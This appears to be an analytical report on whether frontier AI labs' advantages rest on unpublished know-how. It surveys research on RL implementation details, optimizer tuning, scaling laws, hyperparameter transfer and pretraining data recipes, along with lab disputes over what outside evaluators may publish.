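The information that companies try to protect gives some indication of which unpublished details they consider valuable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary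 information to rivals. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another. Such a ban would guard against evaluators passing on what they remember as well as what they copy, so it would restrict the spread of know-how as well as secrets.

Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. Two days after the story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic listed compute and training information among the things it could not share publicly.

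METR published a redacted report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked why passages were missing, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the information was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would not show it to the committee either, and White accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder for others to verify. Anthropic has an interest in describing its secrets as valuable, and nobody outside can check the claim. But if White is right, competitors could speed up their work by reading the missing passages, so at least part of Anthropic's advantage comes from knowledge that is already written down.

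## Experiments on implementation details and hyperparameters

Much of the research on how much unreported details matter began in RL for simulated robots and video games, where a training run takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it thousands of times.

### Simulated robots and video games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of the same algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), using the same settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Their average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. The implementations differed in small details that publications often omit, such as the optimizer used for a supporting network.

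Some variation between runs comes from the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator and so affects, for example, the network's initial weights. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The learning curves of the two groups differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016), so a researcher who presented one group as a new method could have published an improvement that was due to chance. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

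In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the source of the success of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler 2017 successor to TRPO. Both algorithms improve an agent in small steps, because a big change can ruin behavior that already works. TRPO calculates a limit on how far each update may shift the agent's choices. PPO uses a shortcut called clipping, which removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely than it was before the update. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and researchers widely credited clipping for the improvement.

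Engstrom and colleagues began by reading OpenAI's public code for PPO, where they found nine additions that the PPO paper omitted or barely described. They could afford to test only four of them in every combination:

- value clipping, which limits how far the agent's estimate of its future score can move in one update
- reward scaling, which divides rewards by a running measure of their spread
- a particular way of setting the initial weights
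- a learning rate that falls during training

The team tested all 16 on-off combinations of four implementation details: reward scaling, special initial weights, a falling learning rate and value clipping. For each combination, they trained agents at several learning rates with five seeds per rate, and kept the rate with the best average score, so that no detail would look useless merely because the learning rate didn't suit it. Agents reached the highest scores only with the first three details. Value clipping made no such difference.

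To separate the additions from the algorithms, the team then removed the additions from PPO and added corresponding versions to TRPO, which made four programs to compare. Each score below is an average over at least 80 agents.

| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
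| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On the Walker2d robot, PPO's whole advantage over TRPO came from the additions, since plain PPO scored slightly below plain TRPO. On Humanoid, the additions raised TRPO's score by 76%, putting it above PPO's. That comparison slightly favors TRPO, because the researchers searched for the best set of additions for TRPO but gave PPO the set in OpenAI's code. Still, on all three robots, the largest effect of the additions was at least about twice the largest effect of changing the algorithm. Anyone who built PPO from the paper alone would have missed much of the gain.

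In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) at Google put more than 50 such choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents. The agents learned almost nothing when every choice was set at random, so the team varied related choices in groups and kept the rest at values known to work. Making the initial weights in the last layer of the agent's network much smaller raised the Humanoid score by 66%, though RL papers rarely mention how they set initial weights. Value clipping, an undocumented addition in OpenAI's code, lowered scores at every strength the team tried, so people who copied the code faithfully also copied a step that was worth removing.

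*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) turned this scattered knowledge into a checklist, with a link to the line of code for each item. Item 3 is the epsilon constant in the Adam optimizer. OpenAI set it to 10⁻⁵, while the PyTorch default is 10⁻⁸, and the value appears neither in the PPO paper nor among the program's adjustable settings. OpenAI's code also changed over time. On the Atari game Breakout, the PPO paper reported a score of 275, a later version of the code scored 114, and the final version scored about 409. Independent libraries that closely matched the final version scored about 400. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) later did similar work for language models (see the section on post-training).

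### Improvements that fail to transfer

Language models have a similar problem. Researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to the transformer, each with an experiment that shows a gain, but developers have adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in one Google codebase and tested them on a model with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful gain. Most of the rest were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

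One possible explanation was that the team had implemented the changes badly, so it asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Another was that each change needed its own settings. The team tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and only two beat the team's initial settings. The best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. Narang and colleagues concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the code in which they were first tested.

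It is also possible that many of the gains were never real. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 variants, most of them newer, and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times with different seeds. Its average accuracy over 12 tests had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so they treated any gain below about 0.5 points as possible luck. They also corrected for the number of variants, because with 19 useless changes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one would look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Only two changes passed this stricter test, and they raised accuracy by 0.9 and 0.7 points.

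Some of the failures Zhao and colleagues reported may also be due more to their code than to the ideas they tested. One variant, hyper-connections, did worse than the ordinary model, but their shared code did not support part of the published design. They also gave every variant the same settings, which disadvantaged those whose inventors recommended different ones.

If published gains depend on unreported details, a rival needs those details, but if most of the gains are false, it needs to know which ones to ignore. An experienced developer learns which to ignore by running the tests. The list of failures is short and easy to write down, but firms have little reason to publish it.

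### Unequal tuning

The best evidence of false gains comes from optimizers. Most language models have used an optimizer called AdamW, and researchers often claim that a new one reaches the same loss with half the training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that several of these claims relied on the same AdamW baseline, a recipe taken from GPT-3 and applied to a model with about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, enough to match the claimed gain.

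Wen and colleagues then tuned 11 optimizers with equal care. For each, they changed one setting at a time, kept the value with the lowest loss, and repeated the process until no change helped. They measured speed as the data AdamW would have needed to reach a given loss divided by the data the other optimizer used, a ratio like the one Reflection used for Beam. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only 1.1 times as fast. Small tuning errors could reverse the ranking. At twice its best learning rate, an optimizer called Soap lost its lead over one called Mars.

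They also found a flaw in an otherwise careful comparison between AdamW and Sophia, another optimizer. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but the program that fed text to their models did not fully shuffle it, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with shuffled text. With proper shuffling, Sophia was not significantly faster for models under half a billion parameters. A similar fault in the order of text had made the Hugging Face team's loss curve noisy, which puzzled the team.

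Careful teams can disagree about which optimizer is best even when they tune everything. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models over some 30,000 GPU-hours and ranked AdEMAMix and Mars first. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, and they think the main reason for the disagreement is batch size. Their hardware was efficient only with batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000. Mars works by averaging out noise, which is a bigger problem in small batches. This explanation is plausible, but Wen and colleagues say it comes from an initial investigation. If they are right, the ranking of optimizers depended partly on which chips each university had.

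*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine settings or groups of settings to tune for a fair AdamW baseline, from warmup length to numerical precision, and recommends giving each optimizer a comparable tuning budget. Even with equal budgets, the comparison may not be fair. According to *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025), inventors have a "familiarity advantage" because they may tune their own optimizer more skillfully after months of working on it. This is speculation, but it would also help explain why changes invented in Google's codebase did well there. Of all the explanations in these studies, it comes closest to tacit know-how.

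### Settings that interact

A setting that works in one program can fail in another because its effect depends on the other settings. When Henderson and colleagues trained the Hopper robot with PPO, a network with two layers of 64 units scored 2,790, and one with layers of 400 and 300 units scored 61. Each update changed the larger network's behavior about 34 times as much on average, so it probably needed a lower learning rate or tighter clipping. A paper that reported only the best learning rate would mislead a reader who used a different network.

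Developers cannot test every combination. Ten settings with three values each make 59,049. They can, however, choose a subset that still separates most of the effects, a method that statisticians developed for farming and industry. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used it on five changes that developers of large models have adopted or proposed:

- mixture-of-experts layers
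- the Muon optimizer instead of AdamW
- a hybrid design that replaces six of the eight attention layers with layers that keep a running memory
- extra normalization, which rescales the numbers that pass between parts of the model
- a gate that can weaken the output of attention

The models had about 51 million active parameters and trained on 300 million tokens. Five switches have 32 combinations, and Sengupta ran the 16 with an odd number of switches on, each with two seeds. Each switch was on in half the runs, and its effect is the average loss of those runs minus the average loss of the rest. In this subset, the positions of any four switches determine the fifth, so the measured effect of the gate also includes any joint effect of the other four, and more seeds would not separate the two effects.

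Expert layers lowered the loss by 0.098 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and extra normalization by 0.019. The gate had no clear effect on average, but it lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the plain model, so a developer who ran only that test might have adopted the gate.

The gains were mostly additive. If the joint effects of three or more switches are negligible, the hybrid lowered the loss by about 0.049 without Muon and 0.024 with it. Extra normalization instead helped more in combination, lowering the loss by about 0.031 with expert layers but only 0.008 without them. Some of these differences are as large as the improvements that papers report.

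Noise can also hide real gains. With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, which made it look nearly six times as large as it was. By that estimate, only the three biggest effects seemed real. A second seed showed that extra normalization and several interactions also had real effects.

Sengupta acknowledges that part of the expert models' advantage may be due to size, since they had about 161 million parameters in total, three times as many as the others. He also notes that he tuned the learning rate for each optimizer but not for each architecture, used the same held-out text for tuning and for the final comparison, and did not test the models on practical tasks or long documents.

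### Unreported details and tacit skill

These experiments show that details matter, but not that building good models depends on tacit knowledge. Each study also wrote the details down. Once the PPO checklist existed, anyone could look up the value of epsilon. OpenAI had published that value in its code from early on, and the paper's readers lacked it only because they had not read the relevant line of code. In Collins's classification, this was relational knowledge, like the position of the laser's capacitor.

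Finding the details took a lot of compute, however. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a quarter of a million agents to find out which choices mattered, and their readers can use the results without repeating the experiments. If a firm does similar work and doesn't publish it, the results are a secret that its rivals could also discover by running their own experiments.

Noticing that something is wrong does look like skill. During development, Sengupta's models reached a very low loss because a fault in a GPU routine let them use information from the token they were supposed to predict. Tests on narrower models had missed the fault, which appeared only at a particular width. He found it by changing future tokens at the model's real width and checking whether earlier predictions changed. He then wrote that test down as the first thing a team should run when reproducing his work. This fault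 is now documented, but finding the next unfamiliar one will again take somebody who is suspicious of a good result.

Written details also apply only in some settings. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that rescaling the agent's value estimates was crucial for the HalfCheetah and Humanoid robots but did significant harm on Walker2d, so they could only advise readers to check. Sengupta's results similarly show that Muon and the hybrid overlap in a small model, but they don't show a developer what to do with a sixth change.

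None of the experiments tests for tacit knowledge directly, since none compares experienced and inexperienced teams that have the same documents. Narang's correspondence with the inventors comes closest. Six of them examined the code and found nothing missing, so if a hidden ingredient explained the original gains, they could not tell it was missing. Wen's results make weak baselines a more likely explanation for many such cases, at least among optimizers.

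### Small models and large ones

The largest model in these studies has 3 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Beam uses for each token. Reflection learned little from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and Sengupta's models had about a tenth of that number.

Zhao and colleagues checked how well their results held when they increased model size from 1.2 billion to 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that had passed their strict test, made training collapse in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They attribute this to a known instability that grows with the number of layers. Seven other promising changes still beat the ordinary model, but in a different order, and the one that had ranked seventh at the smaller size came first. The finding that all seven still helped is uncertain because the team trained the ordinary model only once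 at the larger size. An unlucky seed in that run would have made every change look better than it was.

The evidence on optimizers is harder to extrapolate. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, and Wen and colleagues calculated from 16 runs that Muon would be slightly worse at 7 billion parameters. Yet the developers of Kimi K2, which is far larger, chose a variant of Muon. They did not train a second Kimi K2 with AdamW, so their choice does not prove that the variant was faster. A frontier developer that has run comparisons at 10 or 20 billion active parameters has results that no public study covers. A rival can use the public studies to decide what to test, but it has to pay for the tests at its own scale.

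## Scaling laws, their correction and hyperparameter transfer

Developers use scaling laws to plan large training runs from small ones, including how to divide a compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. OpenAI published a formula for this in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. In the same years, researchers worked out how to carry settings such as the learning rate from a small model to a large one.

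### Dividing compute between size and data

Compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford a bigger model only by giving it less text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws. With plenty of text, doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 5%. They also worked out which division of compute gave the lowest loss:

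*N* ∝ *C*^0.73 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.27.

With ten times the compute, a developer following these formulas would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 a few months later. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. For that much compute, Kaplan and colleagues' published constants give roughly 190 billion parameters and 280 billion tokens, close to GPT-3's actual figures. Other companies made similar choices. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens.

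Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported that all these models were too large for the amount of text they had read. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and estimated the best division in three ways. It compared training curves to see which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. It also fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size at the bottom of each valley in the loss. Finally, it fitted a formula to all the results:

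*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

Here *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the loss added by a small model and by too little training. When compute is divided optimally between model size and training text, making the model slightly larger lowers the loss by exactly as much as the resulting cut in text raises it. This makes *N* proportional to *C*^(*β*/(*α*+*β*)), so if *α* and *β* are equal, size and data should both grow as the square root of compute. All three methods gave exponents near one half.

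The team tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and MT-NLG on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, *D* = 20*N*. Under this rule *C* = 120*N*², so GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on one trillion tokens.

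### Why the formulas disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had given every model the same schedule and used the loss partway through a run to estimate what a shorter run would have achieved. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the estimate made short runs look worse than they were. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives a similar explanation. But Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result on two datasets, found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential, and traced the gap to three other choices.

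One was to leave the model's vocabulary tables out of the parameter count. These tables convert between tokens and the numbers inside the model, and their size depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers each layer passes along per token. In a model with four layers and a width of 256, the layers have about 3 million parameters, while a table for OpenAI's 50,257 tokens has 13 million. In GPT-3 the table is under half a percent of the total. The parameter count without the tables therefore grows faster than the full count, which inflates the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the tables because doing so gave cleaner fits. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), simulated the DeepMind study with OpenAI's way of counting and got an exponent close to OpenAI's.

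Another choice was the warmup, the period in which the learning rate rises from zero. It lasted 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model with 79 million parameters would train on only that many tokens in total, and many of OpenAI's models were smaller than that. The last choice was to use the same optimizer settings at every size. OpenAI's paper described all of these choices, but researchers took four years to publish a full explanation of their effect.

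DeepMind's paper also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from its plots and found that the published constants did not fit them. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments. The program that fitted the constants had stopped too early. The corrected formula is approximately

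*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366.

The table shows how each source would divide GPT-3's compute.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 190 billion | 280 billion | 1.5 |
| The rule *D* = 20*N* | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 20 |
| DeepMind's formula as published | 25 billion | 2.1 trillion | 87 |
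| DeepMind's formula, corrected | 53 billion | 1.0 trillion | 19 |

A team that trusted DeepMind's published constants would have built a model half the right size. The simple ratio of training tokens to parameters has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind had left the parameter counts of its test models ambiguous, with possible readings differing by up to 15%, but the choice of reading barely changed the ratio.

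### Who knew, and what it was worth

By the corrected formula, a better division of compute between model size and training data would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute. For MT-NLG the figure is about a third, so the mistake wasted a larger share of compute as models grew. This fits one explanation for the late correction in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, which suggests that the error mattered little until runs were huge. The post also suggests that finding the error took many expensive runs. The largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of GPT-3's compute, which a company training models of this size could afford but most universities could not.

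Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. They give no dates or evidence, and they work outside both companies, though Buck calls himself reasonably well connected. If they are right, other developers were building oversized models while at least two firms already had the result. The knowledge would have been withheld but not tacit, since DeepMind got it by running its own experiments, without a leak or a hire.

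The public rule also ignores the cost of running the model after training, because it only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use will prefer a smaller model trained for much longer. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models go up to 100 times past the Chinchilla ratio, partly because RL also requires running the model a great deal. Reflection's Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, 50 times the Chinchilla ratio. How far a developer should exceed the ratio depends on its sales forecasts and RL plans, which it is unlikely to publish.

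Outsiders can now forecast a run's loss, at least for models of moderate size. In spring 2026 Marin, an open model-building project, publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 for a run of 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the result was better than predicted.

### Carrying settings to larger models

A scaling law is reliable only if the models used to fit it had well-chosen settings, and the best learning rate changes with a model's width. Tuning the largest models directly is too expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), at Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a solution in *Tensor Programs V* called maximal update parametrization, or muP.

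One output of a layer is the sum *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where *n* is the width. The weights *w* start out random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √*n*. Engineers therefore make the initial weights about 1/√*n* in size, so that the output starts out the same size at every width.

Training upsets this balance because the Adam optimizer moves every weight by roughly the learning rate *η* at each step, whatever the width *n*, and in directions that push the output the same way. These changes add up instead of canceling, so the output shifts by about *η* × *n*. If the inputs are about 1 in size and *η* is 0.0001, one step shifts the output by about 0.03 at a width of 256 and by about 0.41 at a width of 4,096. A learning rate that suits the small model therefore makes the large one overshoot.

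Dividing the rate by 16 would fix the middle layers but cause a new problem at the input. There the model looks up one row of a table for each token, without summing over the width, so a lower rate would only make the table learn too slowly. No single learning rate suits the whole of a wide model. muP therefore treats the layers differently. This is what it prescribes, with Adam, for a model 16 times as wide:

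| Part of the model | Size of initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input table | unchanged | unchanged |
| Middle layers | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| Output layer | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |

The middle layers learn through the output layer, so their values drift in the direction of its weights. That drift also adds up across the width, so the output layer needs smaller initial weights. The attention calculation needs a similar adjustment. After these changes, each training step alters every layer by about the same amount at any width, so the best base learning rate for a narrow model is also close to the best for a wide one.

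Yang and colleagues tested the method on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Their proxy had the same 32 layers but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, which left it with about 40 million parameters. They searched for good settings on the proxy and used the best ones to train the full model. The search used 7% as much compute as the full run, enough for only about a dozen full-length proxy runs, so the team did hundreds of much shorter ones. The resulting model beat OpenAI's published 6.7-billion-parameter model and roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers also retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different kind of attention. In addition, they trained the new model at higher numerical precision. Some of the gain may come from these differences.

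The theory covers width but not depth. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so in a model with more layers the changes pile up again. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced CompleteP in *Don't be lazy*. The method scales down each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers and adjusts other settings to match. They report that it used 12–34% less compute than the best earlier method.

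Engineers can easily get muP wrong without noticing, because a mis-scaled layer does not crash the program. Microsoft's released code includes a check for this. An engineer trains models of several widths for a few steps and plots the size of the activations in each layer. A line that rises or falls with width points to the faulty layer. The check replaces some of the intuition engineers would otherwise need to read loss curves.

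Frontier developers have their own transfer methods. Meta said in April 2025 that it had set Llama 4's learning rates and initial weights with a technique called MetaP, and that the settings carried over across model width, model depth, batch size and training length. It did not publish the formulas. Competitors can use CompleteP or fit formulas to their own test runs, as Reflection did, so MetaP probably saves Meta some experiments but gives it nothing that others can't find.

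### OpenAI's loss record

Jakub Pachocki, one of the OpenAI researchers who worked on muP, is now the company's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He reports them as log-perplexity, which is the loss in natural-logarithm units (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

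In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the record for METR, which covers 13 models tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Public scaling laws suggest that progress should slow instead, since each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute. If compute were the only cause, it would also have had to grow about seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A company that had been quadrupling its compute every year would have had to multiply it by about 16,000 a year.

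Better methods are one explanation, and OpenAI has published few of them. The LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a less dramatic one in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute all at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That flat stretch makes the later slope look steeper. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, so the recent rate is two to three times the long-run average. That is still fast, but a backlog could plausibly produce it.

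The measurements may also mislead. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokens hold more text on average and are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early slope too flat. The tokenizer change would not easily explain a bend in 2026. The held-out sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

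Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Outsiders could then fit a scaling law to the older models and calculate how much of the later improvement came from better methods and how much from more chips. OpenAI has not released those figures. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the RL that follows. Researchers have fitted separate scaling laws to RL. A competitor that measured its own models on similar code could now estimate how far behind it is in pretraining, but not how much of the gap it could close by buying more chips.

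## Experiments on pretraining data recipes

Scaling laws account for the number of training tokens but not their content. Two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens can have very different abilities if one was trained on better text. A data recipe is the set of decisions about how to turn raw sources into training text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a full recipe for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its data and code along with its weights.

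The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and extracted the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, text that was not in English and pages that were very short, very long or full of symbols, which left 38.7 billion documents. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. The team then removed passages that recurred across pages, such as menus and footers, which made up another 14% of the text. Fewer than 4% of the original documents remained, but they held about 8 trillion tokens.

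The team also added scientific papers, code, mathematical pages and encyclopedia articles. The final 5.93 trillion tokens were 76% web pages, 14% scientific papers and 7% code. After the main run, the team trained the model on 100 billion tokens in a short phase called midtraining. These tokens included a lot of synthetic text, which is text written or rewritten by other models. So a recipe also covers the order in which the data is used.

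### Holding the model fixed

To measure the effect of one of these decisions, researchers train the same model with the same code on the same number of tokens and change only the data. DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark run as a competition, gave every entrant the same pool of raw web text, training code and tests, and fixed the model size and compute at several levels, so entrants could win only by choosing better text. Hugging Face compared versions of its FineWeb corpus in a similar way that year. The Allen Institute reported in *Dolma* (2024) that a revised release of its corpus brought significant gains "holding the model constant".

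If the scores differ by more than chance, the data must be the cause, but the result depends on which tests the researchers chose. The Olmo team built one midtraining mixture without mathematics, code or worked reasoning and another without question-answer and instruction data. The first scored 27.5 on mathematics and 72.5 on question answering, while the second scored 60.8 and 65.9. The team's final mixture came close to the better mathematics score, with 57.3, and slightly beat the better question-answering score, with 73.1. When the team picked its main mixture using only coding tests, or only question-answering tests, the mixture favored that skill, so a developer has to decide what the model is for before it can judge which text is good.

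### What a quality filter buys

Rules catch spam but not muddled writing, so developers also train classifiers to score quality. The Olmo team used fastText, a simple program that learns a list of numbers for each word, averages the lists for all the words in a document, and turns the average *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*w*·*x*)),

where *w* is a set of learned weights. The program learns from examples of good and bad text. Following DataComp-LM, the team took its good examples from chatbot instruction data and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and it added conversations with chatbots. Its bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation more than it resembles the average web page.

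Suppose a pool of 1 trillion tokens contains 200 billion good ones, and a developer has enough compute to train on 250 billion. A random sample would include 50 billion good tokens. If a classifier instead selects 160 billion good tokens and 90 billion poor ones, the model trains on 3.2 times as much good text for the same compute. Matching that without the filter would take 800 billion tokens. With enough compute for 1 trillion tokens, though, the filtered text would last for only a quarter of the run, and the developer would have to repeat it four times or let in worse text. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, cite evidence that about four passes over a dataset are as good as new text, and that further passes help less and less. The right threshold for a filter therefore depends on the size of the run, which a rival may not know.

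The Olmo team faced a similar choice when it drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. Taking the top quarter once did worse than taking several copies of the top 5% and filling the rest of the budget with the next-best pages. With two copies of the top 5%, for example, the mixture would include only pages from the top 20%.

Filters do not always help much. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open 3-billion-parameter model and more than 200 ablations behind it. One ablation compared two training runs of 500 billion tokens each, one with code filtered only by simple rules and the other with code also screened by a large language model. With the extra screening, the average coding score rose from 48.5 to 49.6, and the average over all 19 tests rose by 0.27 points. The second gain could easily be luck, since it is not much larger than the variation between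 random seeds in the Tencent study.

### Choosing the proportions

In Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, the Allen Institute and two universities explain how to choose a mixture without training the full model many times. The first step is to train a "swarm" of small models, each on a different random mixture. Theirs had 30 million parameters and read 3 billion tokens each. They scored every model on 52 tasks by how many bits it needed to encode the correct answer, per byte of text, so a lower score is better. For each task *i* they then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mixture:

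*f*ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ · *p*).

*p* is the list of proportions, *A*ᵢ holds a fitted number for each kind of text, and *c*ᵢ is a floor. Finally, a program searches for the mixture with the lowest average predicted score. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the pool's natural proportions, because the predictions are imperfect and the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in practice.

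The supply of text also limits the search. If a pool has *N*ⱼ tokens of some kind, the run needs *R* tokens in total, and each token can be used at most *k* times, then that kind's share *p*ⱼ cannot exceed *kN*ⱼ/*R*. Olmo 3 had 137 billion tokens of code for a run of 5.93 trillion tokens, so a limit of four uses would cap code at 9.2%. The team used 6.9%, so each piece of code appeared about three times in the run.

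The method takes little compute. Chen and colleagues recommend at least three small runs for each kind of text, plus three more, or 75 for the 24 web topics. By the 6 × *N* × *D* formula, those runs take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.02% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In one test with a 1-billion-parameter model, training on the best mixture took a third as many steps to reach the same performance as training on natural proportions.

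Earlier papers on mixing pretraining data left out much of what a reader would need. Chen and colleagues listed seven choices that anyone using these methods must make, and found that earlier papers often did not justify theirs. One method trained four small models and another trained 512. Each had its own prediction formula, with evidence that the formula fitted well, but the best formula changed with the number of small models.

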